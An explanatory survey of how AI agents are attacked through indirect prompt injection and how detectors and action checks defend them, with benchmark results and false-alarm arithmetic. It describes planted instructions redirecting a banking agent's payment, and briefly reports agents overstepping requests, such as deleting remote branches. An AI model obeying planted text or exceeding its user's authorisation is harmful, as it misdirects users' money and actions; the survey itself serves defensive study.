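# Injection Detectors and Action Checks for AI Agents

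## How an agent acts on what it reads, and where a check can be placed

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. It might search a mailbox, open a file or make a payment. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in an email or a web page in the hope that the agent will carry them out. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Two kinds of safeguard for agents are injection detectors, which screen text for planted instructions before the agent reads it, and action checks, which examine what the agent proposes to do before it does it.

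### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the core of OpenAI's coding agent, and of AI agents generally, as a loop that takes a user's input and has the model generate either tool calls or a reply.

Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay an invoice. The software sends the model the user's message and a description of each tool it may use. The model cannot open the invoice itself, so it writes a tool call, which names a file-reading tool and gives the file name as the argument. The software executes the call and appends the tool output, here the full text of the invoice, to everything the model has read so far. The model runs again on this longer text and proposes a payment, with the supplier's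 account number and the amount as arguments. The software executes that call and appends the bank's confirmation. The model then writes a final response telling the user that the payment has gone through. Longer tasks repeat the same steps.

Now suppose an attacker has added a line to the invoice with an instruction to send money to another account. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents, includes a similar pairing, in which the user wants a bill paid and the attacker wants as much of the user's money as possible. Nothing changes until the model reads the invoice. If the model then takes the planted line for an instruction, its next tool call is a well-formed payment to the attacker. According to *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), most agent software puts little or nothing between a proposed call and its execution.

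### Why planted text can pass for an instruction

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first people used it to mean a user typing hostile text directly. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues described the indirect form, in which an attacker with no access to the system leaves text where a model is likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat and on code-completion engines, and argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions.

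Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent remedy exists for language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, with no strict separation between the user's request and the supplier's invoice. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider can induce it to misuse. On this view, developers can reduce the risk but may never be able to eliminate it.

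Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of text in role tags that label it as the user's message, the model's own reasoning, a tool output and so on. They also train models to treat tool outputs as information that carries no authority. If models reliably kept track of the tags, the planted line in the invoice would be harmless. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether they do. It wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only from the tags' effect on the activations.

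They then applied the classifier to a short conversation with the open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, it gave the passages of model reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. The average was 83 per cent with every tag removed, and 85 per cent with the whole conversation tagged as user text. The tags hardly affected the result, which depended mainly on how the text sounded. This was only one conversation, but Ye and colleagues found the same tendency in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2 per cent where the classifier measured least confusion about roles to 70 per cent where it measured most.

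Models refuse many familiar injections. They might do so because they detect where the text came from, or because the request resembles attacks from their training. Ye and colleagues think the evidence favours the second explanation. If they are right, a model's refusal of a familiar attack is weak evidence that it will refuse one in unfamiliar wording. This is the main reason for adding checks outside the model.

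### Four places for a check

Software can run checks at four points in the loop: on the user's message, on each tool output before the model reads it, on each proposed call before it runs, and on the final response. Microsoft supports the same four in Foundry, its platform for building agents, although the two that concern tools were still in preview when it wrote the documentation. Checks on the user's message and the final response run once per request. Checks on tool outputs and proposed calls run on every turn of the loop, so in a task with ten tool calls each of these checks runs ten times, and each run can catch a problem or make a mistake.

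In the invoice case, a check on the user's message would find nothing, because the user's request is honest and the attacker's line is in a file that the agent has not yet opened. Such a check can catch a user who is trying to misuse the agent, or hostile text that the user has copied from a web page and pasted into the message, a route that Greshake and colleagues also describe. The message is still useful later, because it is the best record of what the user asked for.

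The tool output is the first place a check can catch the planted line. A detector placed there can scan the whole invoice, but it cannot determine whether the model would have followed the line. It usually does not have the user's request either. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors, of which only one can take the request as an input, and its documentation does not mention that use. The missing request matters because harmless documents are full of instructions. A legitimate invoice, for example, includes instructions to pay a certain sum into a certain account by a certain date. When a detector flags an output, the software can drop it, which in this case protects the money but leaves the bill unpaid. It can also stop the task and ask a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a milder response for the company's coding agent,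 in which the model still receives the text but with a warning attached.

A check on a proposed call receives the tool's name and arguments, such as a payment tool with an account and an amount. AEGIS, which Yuan and colleagues built for this point in the loop, returns allow, block or pending, and a pending call waits for a person. The check may also receive context. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, for example, provides for a snapshot that can include the user's role and the state of the conversation.

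The call shows which account would receive the money, but it is harder to establish whether that account is the right one, because the user said only "pay the invoice" and never named an account. The correct account number is in the invoice, which also contains the attacker's planted line. That line may mislead a check that reads the invoice, as it may mislead the agent, but without the invoice the check cannot compare the proposed account with the supplier's. For Claude Code, Anthropic withholds tool outputs from the permission checker, the model that decides whether an action falls within what the user authorised. Anthropic accepts that the checker then cannot tell whether the agent found a value in a tool output or made it up.

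A policy sets limits on the agent's behaviour in a form that software can evaluate. It could avoid the difficulty by using a list of approved payees, if somebody has drawn one up. Forbidding the payment tool altogether would not work, because the user's task needs it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17 per cent of their test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

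A check on the final response comes too late to stop a money transfer, but it can still keep private data or a dangerous link out of the reply. It also applies to attacks that need no unauthorised tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a user who asks for a hotel recommendation, where one hotel's listing contains text that steers the model into always choosing that hotel. The harm is entirely in the answer, so a check on tool calls has nothing to block. The answer also looks like any other recommendation, so a check that reads only the final response will probably miss the attack. Checking the tool output is more promising in this case.

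### Injection, overreach and honest mistakes

An agent can send money to the wrong place without any attacker. Anthropic distinguishes a hijacked agent from one that oversteps while trying to help and from one that makes an honest mistake. In one example from its internal incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a software project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In another, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and it picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

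The banking agent could go wrong in the same ways. It might find two more overdue bills in the folder and pay those too, or misread an amount of 1,200 as 12,000. A detector that screened these invoices would correctly raise no alarm, because it addresses only injection and nobody had planted anything in them. An action check can address all three causes, because it examines the payment itself, whatever led to it. Whether it catches a particular error depends on what it can compare the payment with. For example, a payment of 12,000 to an approved supplier breaks no rule unless somebody has set a limit on the amount.

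Anthropic lists a fourth possible cause, a model pursuing a goal of its own, but said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. Blocking the action would be the remedy in that case too.

### Measures of error

Every check can err in two directions, and a rate means little until one knows what it is a share of. Liu ran detectors on AgentDojo tool outputs, 432 with planted instructions and 585 without. A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of the harmless outputs, and the best detector then caught 82.2 per cent of the injected ones. In round numbers that gives these counts:

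| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected outputs | 355 | 77 | 432 |
| Harmless outputs | 6 | 579 | 585 |

The detector flags 355 of the 432 injected outputs, a detection rate of about 82 per cent. It misses the other 77, a miss rate of about 18 per cent. It also flags 6 of the 585 harmless outputs, a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent. A lower threshold would catch more injections but raise more false alarms. Liu chose the threshold using the same harmless outputs as the test, which makes the detectors look slightly better than they would in a real deployment, where the threshold has to be fixed in advance.

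Even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent produces many false alarms, because harmless outputs vastly outnumber injected ones in ordinary use. Suppose one output in a thousand carries an injection. Among 100,000 outputs, this detector would catch about 82 of the 100 injected ones and flag about 999 harmless ones, so only one alarm in thirteen would be genuine. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of outputs a task reads. If each output independently has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a task that reads twenty outputs has about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one.

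The same arithmetic applies to an action check. Its miss rate is the share of unauthorised actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of authorised actions it blocks. Actions are harder to label than tool outputs, though. Liu could identify injected outputs mechanically, by running the same tool calls with and without the attack and comparing the results, but whether a user authorised an action is often a matter of interpretation, as the request about the old branches shows.

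Unlike these rates, which describe the check, the attack success rate and utility describe the agent as a whole. The attack success rate can be well below a detector's miss rate, since the model may ignore an injection that the detector let through. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Debenedetti and colleagues measure it with and without an attack, and under attack they count a task only if the agent solves it without harmful side effects. Utility has to be reported alongside the attack success rate, because an agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero but complete no tasks.

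### Four benchmarks

Most measurements in this field use four public collections of test cases. AgentDojo places agents in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments. At its 2024 release, it combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests, which ordinary code scores by inspecting the state of the environment afterwards; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In each case, it gives the agent one injected tool output and records what the agent does next. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, which plants instructions for 250 attacker goals in emails, web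 pages, tables, articles and answers to coding questions. It scores the model's written response and involves no tool calls. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has no attacker; it tests whether customer-service agents for a shop and an airline can help a simulated user while following a written policy, and it scores the final state of the database.

τ-bench has no attacker, so it is a good source of harmless tool outputs for counting false alarms. To measure detection, Liu had to add injected text and put it in the product names in the shop's catalogue, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. All the injections are static attacks, meaning their wording was fixed in advance and not tailored to the detector under test. An adaptive attacker, who revises the text in response to what the detector catches, would evade detection more often, so Liu treats the measured detection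 rates as upper bounds.

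## How an injection detector turns text into a verdict

Most released injection detectors are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a language model that reads a whole text at once and turns it into numbers, whereas the model inside an agent writes more text. Developers take an encoder with general training, often one from Microsoft's DeBERTa family, and train it further on examples labelled harmless or injected. The resulting classifier runs beside the agent, which needs no changes.

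### From tokens to a score

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks a banking agent to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short record with the message "Password updated." Suppose the software screens this output with PIGuard, an encoder detector with 184 million parameters.

A tokeniser first cuts the record into tokens and adds a marker at the beginning. The encoder looks up a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each token. At this stage the vector for "updated" is the same in every text. The encoder's layers then revise each token's vector through attention, which calculates a weight for each of the other tokens and mixes in their vectors in those proportions. After the last layer, the vector for "updated" reflects the words around it, and the vector for the opening marker, which stands for no word, reflects the whole record.

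A classification layer converts the marker's vector into two numbers, *a* for "harmless" and *b* for "injected". The softmax function turns these into a score between 0 and 1:

score = eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If the two numbers are equal, the score is 0.5. If *b* exceeds *a* by 3, the score is 0.95. The default threshold is 0.5, so the software would flag a text that scores 0.95.

Liu found that PIGuard gives the harmless password confirmation a score of 1.00. A score rounds to 1.00 only if *b* exceeds *a* by more than 5, so a slightly higher threshold would still flag the confirmation. If the software drops flagged outputs, the user's task fails even though there was no attack.

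Some detectors have more than two classes. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's first Prompt Guard separates jailbreaks, in which a user tries to override the model's safety training, from instructions planted in third-party data. Liu added the probabilities of these two classes to get a single score for tool outputs.

A softmax score of 0.95 does not mean that 95 per cent of texts with that score contain an injection. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, cite earlier evidence that neural networks tend to be overconfident. Temperature scaling can reduce this problem by dividing *a* and *b* by a constant chosen on separate examples, so that scores match observed frequencies more closely. This can make a threshold easier to choose, but in a two-class detector it does not change the order of the scores, so a harmless text that outscored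 a real injection will still outscore it afterwards. Akinrele and Gowda therefore assess how well a detector ranks texts separately from how well it decides which to block. In their tests, the best detector depended on the kind of text.

### Long texts and the highest score

The DeBERTa detectors in Liu's comparison process at most 512 tokens at a time, and some newer ones process 2,048. Many web pages and documents are longer. Some detectors cut off the excess, so they miss any injection placed after the cut. Others divide the text into windows, score each one and keep the highest score. Averaging the scores would work poorly, because one planted sentence in a long report would barely change the average.

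Meta instructs Prompt Guard users to split text into 512-token segments, so a 5,000-token report needs ten. An injection that crosses the boundary between two segments does not appear whole in either one. Sheltron, a detector built for agents, uses overlapping 1,024-token windows that start every 768 tokens, so any passage of up to 256 tokens falls entirely within at least one window.

Keeping the highest score raises the number of false alarms, which accumulate over the windows of a document just as they do over the outputs in a task. If each of *w* harmless windows independently has a probability *f* of a false alarm, the probability for the whole document is

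1 − (1 − *f*)ʷ

If *f*, the false-alarm rate per window, is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6 per cent for a document of ten windows and 33 per cent for one of forty. To keep that chance at 1 per cent for a ten-window document, the developer would have to lower *f* to about 0.1 per cent by raising the threshold, and the detector would then miss more injections. Windows of the same document are rarely independent, because they share a format and a subject. False alarms therefore tend to cluster in the same documents, and the true rate per document lies between *f* and the result of the formula. A developer can measure the true rate directly by setting the threshold on whole documents instead of single windows.

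### What the classifier learns from

During training, the software gives the encoder a labelled text, compares the score with the label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) documented this process in unusual detail, since most developers had released their detectors without the training data. Li and Liu collected 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injected ones, mainly from twenty public datasets. These datasets barely covered some formats that attackers often use, such as CSV files, so Li and Liu had a language model write several hundred more injected examples in seventeen formats.

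A classifier can fit such data by taking a shortcut. The word "ignore" is more common in injections than in ordinary requests, so a detector may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of an injection. Li and Liu gave a popular detector from ProtectAI a programmer's question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning. The detector's attention fell overwhelmingly on "ignore", and it classified the question as an injection. They then built NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three such trigger words. The open-source detectors they tested classified fewer than 60 per cent of the sentences correctly.

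To fix this, they feed a trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so flagging one shows that the detector has learned a shortcut. A language model then writes 1,000 harmless texts around random combinations of the flagged tokens, and they add these to the training data. *CAPTURE* (2025) extends the idea to particular applications. It trains separate DeBERTa detectors for Python programming, films and shares, with harmless examples that put trigger words into requests typical of each subject.

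This repair addresses only the false alarms that words cause, and there are other causes. Li and Liu's own detector, later renamed PIGuard, gives "Password updated" a score of 1.00. This may be partly because a short record returned by a tool looks little like the prompts and documents in the training data.

Another approach is to label the text for the classifier. sheltron-ai's *prompt guard 68m*, the model card for Sheltron, describes special tokens that mark a text's role, trust level and source. The agent's software adds these tokens, and the card's example code lists them as reserved, presumably to prevent forged labels inside a document. Liu compared two source labels on the same harmless outputs. When the label was "tool result" instead of "other", the false-positive rate fell from 28.6 to 10.6 per cent on AgentDojo and from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent on τ-bench. With the threshold reset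 to allow a 1 per cent false-positive rate, however, the more specific label lowered detection on AgentDojo from 30.3 to 20.1 per cent and raised it only slightly on τ-bench. The label mostly shifted the scores and did little to help the detector distinguish injections from harmless text.

### DataSentinel and the missing key

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) detects planted instructions by testing whether a language model follows them. The software generates a secret key of seven random characters. It tells a separate detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then appends the tool output. The output passes if the model's answer contains the key. Otherwise, the model has probably followed an instruction in the tool output, so the software flags that output.

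An earlier version of this test, known-answer detection, used an ordinary language model, which makes two kinds of error. It may resist an injection and repeat the key, so that the injection passes, or it may fail to repeat the key after a harmless text. DataSentinel reduces both by training the detection model to be easier to hijack. Let L be a measure of error that is small when the model outputs the key. Training then seeks to minimise

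β × L(harmless texts) − L(injected texts)

The first term rewards the model for repeating the key after a harmless text, the second rewards it for failing to repeat the key after an injected one, and β sets their relative weight.

Fixed examples would prepare the detection model only for familiar attacks, so its training is a game against a simulated attacker. The attacker revises the injected texts so that the detection model still repeats the key and the agent's model still carries out the planted task. Without the second requirement, the attacker could win with text that doesn't hijack the agent. The detection model then trains on the revised texts, and the attacker revises them again. Liu, Jia and colleagues found that three rounds were enough and that more rounds added little.

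In tests on seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarisation, DataSentinel missed at most 7 per cent of injections from nine existing attacks and raised almost no false alarms. It did far worse when the injected task was of the same type as the user's. When both tasks were sentiment analysis, it missed 87 per cent of injections from an attacker who had adapted to it. In that case, an attacker can mislead the agent with false data alone, which gives the detection model no instruction to follow.

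The test also flags some harmless instructions. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, ran DataSentinel on ordinary requests to a recipe assistant, and it flagged between 37 and 40 per cent of them. This was a hard case for DataSentinel, which was designed to check data, because a user's request is itself an instruction. But tool outputs also contain legitimate instructions, and the detection model can't compare them with the user's request because it doesn't see that request.

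### A judge that knows the task

A task-aware judge sees the user's request along with the tool's output. Liu built two by prompting general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, without further training. The prompt contains the request, the tool's name and the first 6,000 characters of its output. Liu instructs the judge to answer "Yes" if the output attempts to steer the assistant into actions or tasks beyond the user's request, and "No" when the text merely describes a procedure or contains ordinary requests between people.

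The software does not wait for a written answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the score compares two of them:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.6, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.33. A plain answer would have been "No", while the score also reflects the chance of "Yes". A developer who wants to catch more injections can set the threshold below 0.33, which would flag this text.

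At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the judges caught between 54 and 78 per cent of the injections in the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. The Llama model's training data ends six months before AgentDojo appeared, so the model cannot have memorised that benchmark. Both judges did poorly on some kinds of attack, perhaps because of how the question was worded. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught more than 60 per cent of attacks planted in code but only 1 per cent of those that change how the assistant answers the user's own question, for example by reversing the text. The judge's prompt was about unrequested actions and tasks, and a reversed answer may not seem to be either. Liu tried only one prompt, so the cause remains uncertain.

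Giving a model the user's request does not always improve detection. When Liu gave the request to Sheltron, which can accept it but has no documented training in using it, detection on AgentDojo at the same 1 per cent rate fell from 20.1 to 9.0 per cent. Even a capable judge may miss the attacker's line in the invoice, because an account number for the payment fits the request to pay the invoice.

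### Signals inside the agent's model

The detectors described so far use a separate model to examine the text. Others check the agent's own model for traces that an injection leaves as the model reads it. This requires access to the model's internal calculations, which developers have for open-weight models but not for models they can reach only through a company's interface.

Attention Tracker uses the model's attention weights. Each layer has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and in some heads attention moves away from the user's task when an injection is present. The method finds these heads with a few dozen simple examples. For a new text, it measures how much attention each chosen head gives to the user's task and to the outside text just before the model starts to answer. If the task gets 0.1 and the outside text gets 0.3, the task has a quarter of the total and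 the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Other methods use activations, the vectors the model computes in its layers. PIShield applies a simple classifier, trained on clean and injected prompts, to the activations at the last token of the prompt. An exposure probe works in much the same way on activations from just before the answer begins, but its training examples come from agents that have just read an injected tool output and agents that have not. J-Lens, originally a general research tool, translates activations into words the model is inclined to produce, and a classifier then checks for words such as "fraud" or "injection". A role probe, like the ones Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion, measures how far the model represents outside text as though it came from a more trusted source.

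Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested adapted versions of all five on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They gave each model 2,000 injected prompts and checked whether its response did what the attacker wanted. Qwen followed 800 of the injections and Gemma 569. They compared the successful attacks, and separately the unsuccessful ones, with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The results below are AUROC values, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

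| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The first three methods did better on attacks that succeeded, while J-Lens and PIShield did better on attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the first three respond to the planted text's influence on the coming answer, and that the other two respond to the model's recognition that something is wrong. A blatant injection is easy to recognise and refuse, but a model can recognise an injection without refusing it. Gupta and Tembey cite an earlier study of 634 cases in which a probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47 per cent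 of them, the model explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action.

A single overall figure can hide this difference. PIShield has the best overall result on Gemma, 0.935, but 1,431 of the 2,000 attacks in that average failed even with no detector. Attention Tracker did better on the attacks that worked.

The evidence for the two kinds of signal is still thin, since it comes from two models of similar size and one prompt format. To get enough successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey also replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with reworded versions that succeeded. The successful attacks therefore differ from the failed ones in wording as well as outcome, and some methods may have responded to the wording.

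### PVDetector and the limits of an agent's purpose

PVDetector also reads activations, but checks them for a conflict with the agent's declared purpose. Wang and colleagues designed it for agents with a narrow job, such as a recipe assistant whose developer has told it to refuse everything else. They collect about thirty pairs of requests and need no examples of attacks. Each pair has one request that the policy allows, such as how to make a cake, and one that it forbids, such as why people should recycle.

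The method runs both requests through the agent's model and records the activations at the last token. In each layer it subtracts the allowed request's activations from the forbidden one's and averages the differences over all pairs. The result is a vector **v** that points from "allowed" towards "forbidden". When Wang and colleagues translated these vectors into words, they got "sorry", "unable", "outside" and "irrelevant". For a new input with activations **h**, the score in each layer is

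score = (**h** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖

which measures how far the input lies in the forbidden direction. PVDetector combines the scores from the layers that best separate the two kinds of request and compares the total with a threshold.

An attack lowered the score of a forbidden request, but the score usually stayed well above that of an allowed one, even when the assistant answered. Across three models, PVDetector missed at most 0.33 per cent of the attacks on the recipe assistant. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to allow at most 1 per cent false positives on 100 harmless requests, but the rate on the remaining requests ranged from 0.34 to 2.68 per cent. One per cent of 100 requests is a single error, which is too few to set a threshold precisely.

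Each agent needs its own vectors. When Wang and colleagues used a travel planner's vectors for the recipe assistant, PVDetector missed 27 per cent of one type of attack on the Llama model. The tests also covered only forbidden requests from users, not instructions planted in tool outputs. The approach is further limited for the banking agent, whose declared purpose is to make payments, because a payment to an attacker still fits that purpose.

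### What should count as an injection

These designs differ partly because their makers disagree about what a detector should flag. On the strict view, any instruction in a tool output is suspect, because data should never be a source of instructions. A detector can apply this rule without knowing the user's task. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlignSentinel* that the rule causes needless false alarms. In their example, a writing assistant calls a grammar tool, which returns advice to simplify complex sentences. The rule would flag this advice because it is an instruction, even though it is what the user wanted.

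An injection detector can sort inputs into three classes. A misaligned instruction tries to override the user's task, an aligned instruction is consistent with it, and a non-instruction input only gives information. Suppose a user asks for discounts on running shoes. A list of current offers is information. If the list also includes a suggestion to apply the codes at checkout, it contains an aligned instruction. Text that directs the agent to some other job contains a misaligned instruction, and it is the only one of the three that should raise an alarm.

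AlignSentinel sorts texts into these classes using the attention between the tool output and the request inside the agent's model. It pairs every output token with every request token and collects each pair's attention weight from every head of every layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each pair yields 1,024 numbers. A request of 20 tokens and an output of 300 make 6,000 pairs. The more accurate version passes each pair's numbers through a small neural network, averages the results and applies a three-way softmax. Attention Tracker, by comparison, uses only a few heads and reduces them to one average.

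Jia and colleagues invented ten agents in each of eight fields, such as shopping and teaching. In each field they trained the detector on the tool outputs of eight agents and tested it on those of the other two. With each of three models, the more accurate version averaged about 1 per cent false positives and at most 3 per cent misses. These low error rates do not show that the detector can judge alignment. Jia and colleagues also trained an ordinary DeBERTa classifier on the same examples, with aligned instructions labelled harmless. Its only input was the tool output, yet it made no errors or almost none in five of the eight fields. In those fields the wording alone must have been enough to tell the classes apart. A harder test would pair the same sentence with two requests, one that it was aligned with and one that it was not.

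Their claim that existing detectors flag any instruction is also not true of every detector. In the same tests, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on tool outputs but missed at least 70 per cent of misaligned instructions in every field.

The strict view has the advantage that an attacker cannot evade it by sounding helpful. If a detector lets aligned instructions pass, attackers will try to write them, and the false account number in the invoice comes close. Vague requests make this easier. When a user asks an agent to deal with the morning's email, almost any instruction in an email could belong to the task. But the strict view would also flag the genuine invoice, since it contains an instruction to pay. The definition of an injection determines whether that alarm is correct or a false positive, so error rates measured under different definitions are not directly comparable.

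### Size, cost and delay

The encoders in Liu's comparison have between 68 and 596 million parameters, while the judges have 7 or 8 billion. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the "86M" in the model's name excludes another 192 million parameters in the table of token vectors, which take up memory but add little computation. The model can run without a graphics processor. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* recommends a smaller 22M version, which is slightly worse at detection, to developers who have limited hardware and handle only English text.

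Wang and colleagues timed several designs on the same graphics processor, with short requests to the recipe assistant:

| Detector | Seconds per text | Model it uses |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI and Prompt Guard 2 | 0.05 | Separate encoder |
| PVDetector | 0.11 | The agent's own |
| DataSentinel | 1.45 | Separate language model |
| Attention Tracker | 1.59 | The agent's own |

For a task with twenty short tool outputs, the encoders would add about one second and DataSentinel about 29. Longer outputs take longer to check, and the encoder has to run again for each extra window. The delay matters less when the agent itself is slow. In DataSentinel's own tests on older hardware, each check took 1.6 seconds, while the main model took 15.3 seconds to complete a task. A version with 1 billion parameters cut the check to 0.7 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. Training the standard version took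 about three hours and cost $0.90 in rented computing time.

Using the agent's own model avoids keeping a second model in memory, but it can slow the agent. Gupta and Tembey had to run Attention Tracker without the usual optimised attention software, because that software does not return the attention weights. AlignSentinel needs the same weights from every layer and head, so it probably has the same problem.

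## False alarms and missed injections in agents' tool outputs

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. The ratio depends on the base rate, the share of tool outputs that carry an injection.

### How many alarms are real

Call the base rate *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*. The chance that an output carries an injection and the detector flags it is *p* × *d*. The chance that an output is harmless and the detector flags it anyway is (1 − *p*) × *f*. Dividing the genuine alarms by all alarms gives

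share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The best detector in Liu's comparison caught 82 per cent of AgentDojo injections at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If one output in 10,000 carries an injection, then at these rates a million outputs would produce about 82 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.8 per cent of alarms would be real. A reviewer would go through about 123 alarms for every injection caught.

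Even if the detector caught every injection, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 1 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent, with detection unchanged, would raise it to 7.6 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 12,000 harmless outputs.

The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the test's accuracy alone, ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this idea to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. In the paper's medical example, a test is 99 per cent accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

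Axelsson imagined a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to keep false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw so many false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, and doubted that any system could reach one in 100,000 while still catching most intrusions.

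Axelsson had to guess the base rate, but there is now a measurement for injections on web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They separated real injections from harmless matches, partly by hand, and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. At that rate, a detector that catches 82 per cent of injections and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless pages would raise about 1,500 false alarms for each injection it caught.

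The true rate is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses injections that are worded differently. The rate also varies between agents. The 9,676 pages belong to 285 hosts, so most agents would never encounter them, while an agent that works through one of those sites might encounter hundreds. Many of the injections come from site owners who want to keep AI crawlers away from their content rather than hijack agents. The rate would also be different in an inbox that an attacker has targeted. One in 10,000 is therefore only an assumption, and a developer should repeat the calculation with several values.

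The search also produced false alarms. Only 12,075 of its 27,860 matches in Common Crawl were real injections. The rest came from places such as tutorials, software documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Google also scanned Common Crawl and reported an "overwhelming number of false positive detections", many of them in research papers, educational posts and security articles. An agent that helps a security researcher would often read such pages.

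### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

The person who reviews alarms cares how many are real. The agent's user is more likely to notice how many tasks fail. False alarms accumulate over a task's outputs as they do over the windows of a long text. If they are independent, all *n* harmless outputs pass with a probability of (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance that the detector flags at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

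| False-positive rate per output | 5 outputs | 20 outputs | 50 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 87.8% | 99.5% |

A false-positive rate that seems tolerable for a single text can make a detector useless for a long task. If an agent reads twenty harmless tool outputs per task, the detector needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05 per cent, or one output in 2,000, to interrupt at most 1 per cent of tasks.

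### Comparing detectors where false alarms are rare

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) concluded from the base-rate problem that researchers should compare detectors at fixed, low false-positive rates, and chose 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. Their test set mixes ordinary chatbot requests with inputs that applications send to a model, which combine a developer's instructions with data that may contain an injection.

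Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 22.8 per cent of the injections in this set and flagged 2.9 per cent of the harmless texts at its default threshold of 0.5. Jacob and colleagues doubted that any provider would accept a detector that wrongly blocked 3 per cent of harmless use. They had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to cut false positives to 1 per cent, and detection fell to 12.8 per cent. Meta had reported 71 per cent detection at the same false-positive rate on its own test data.

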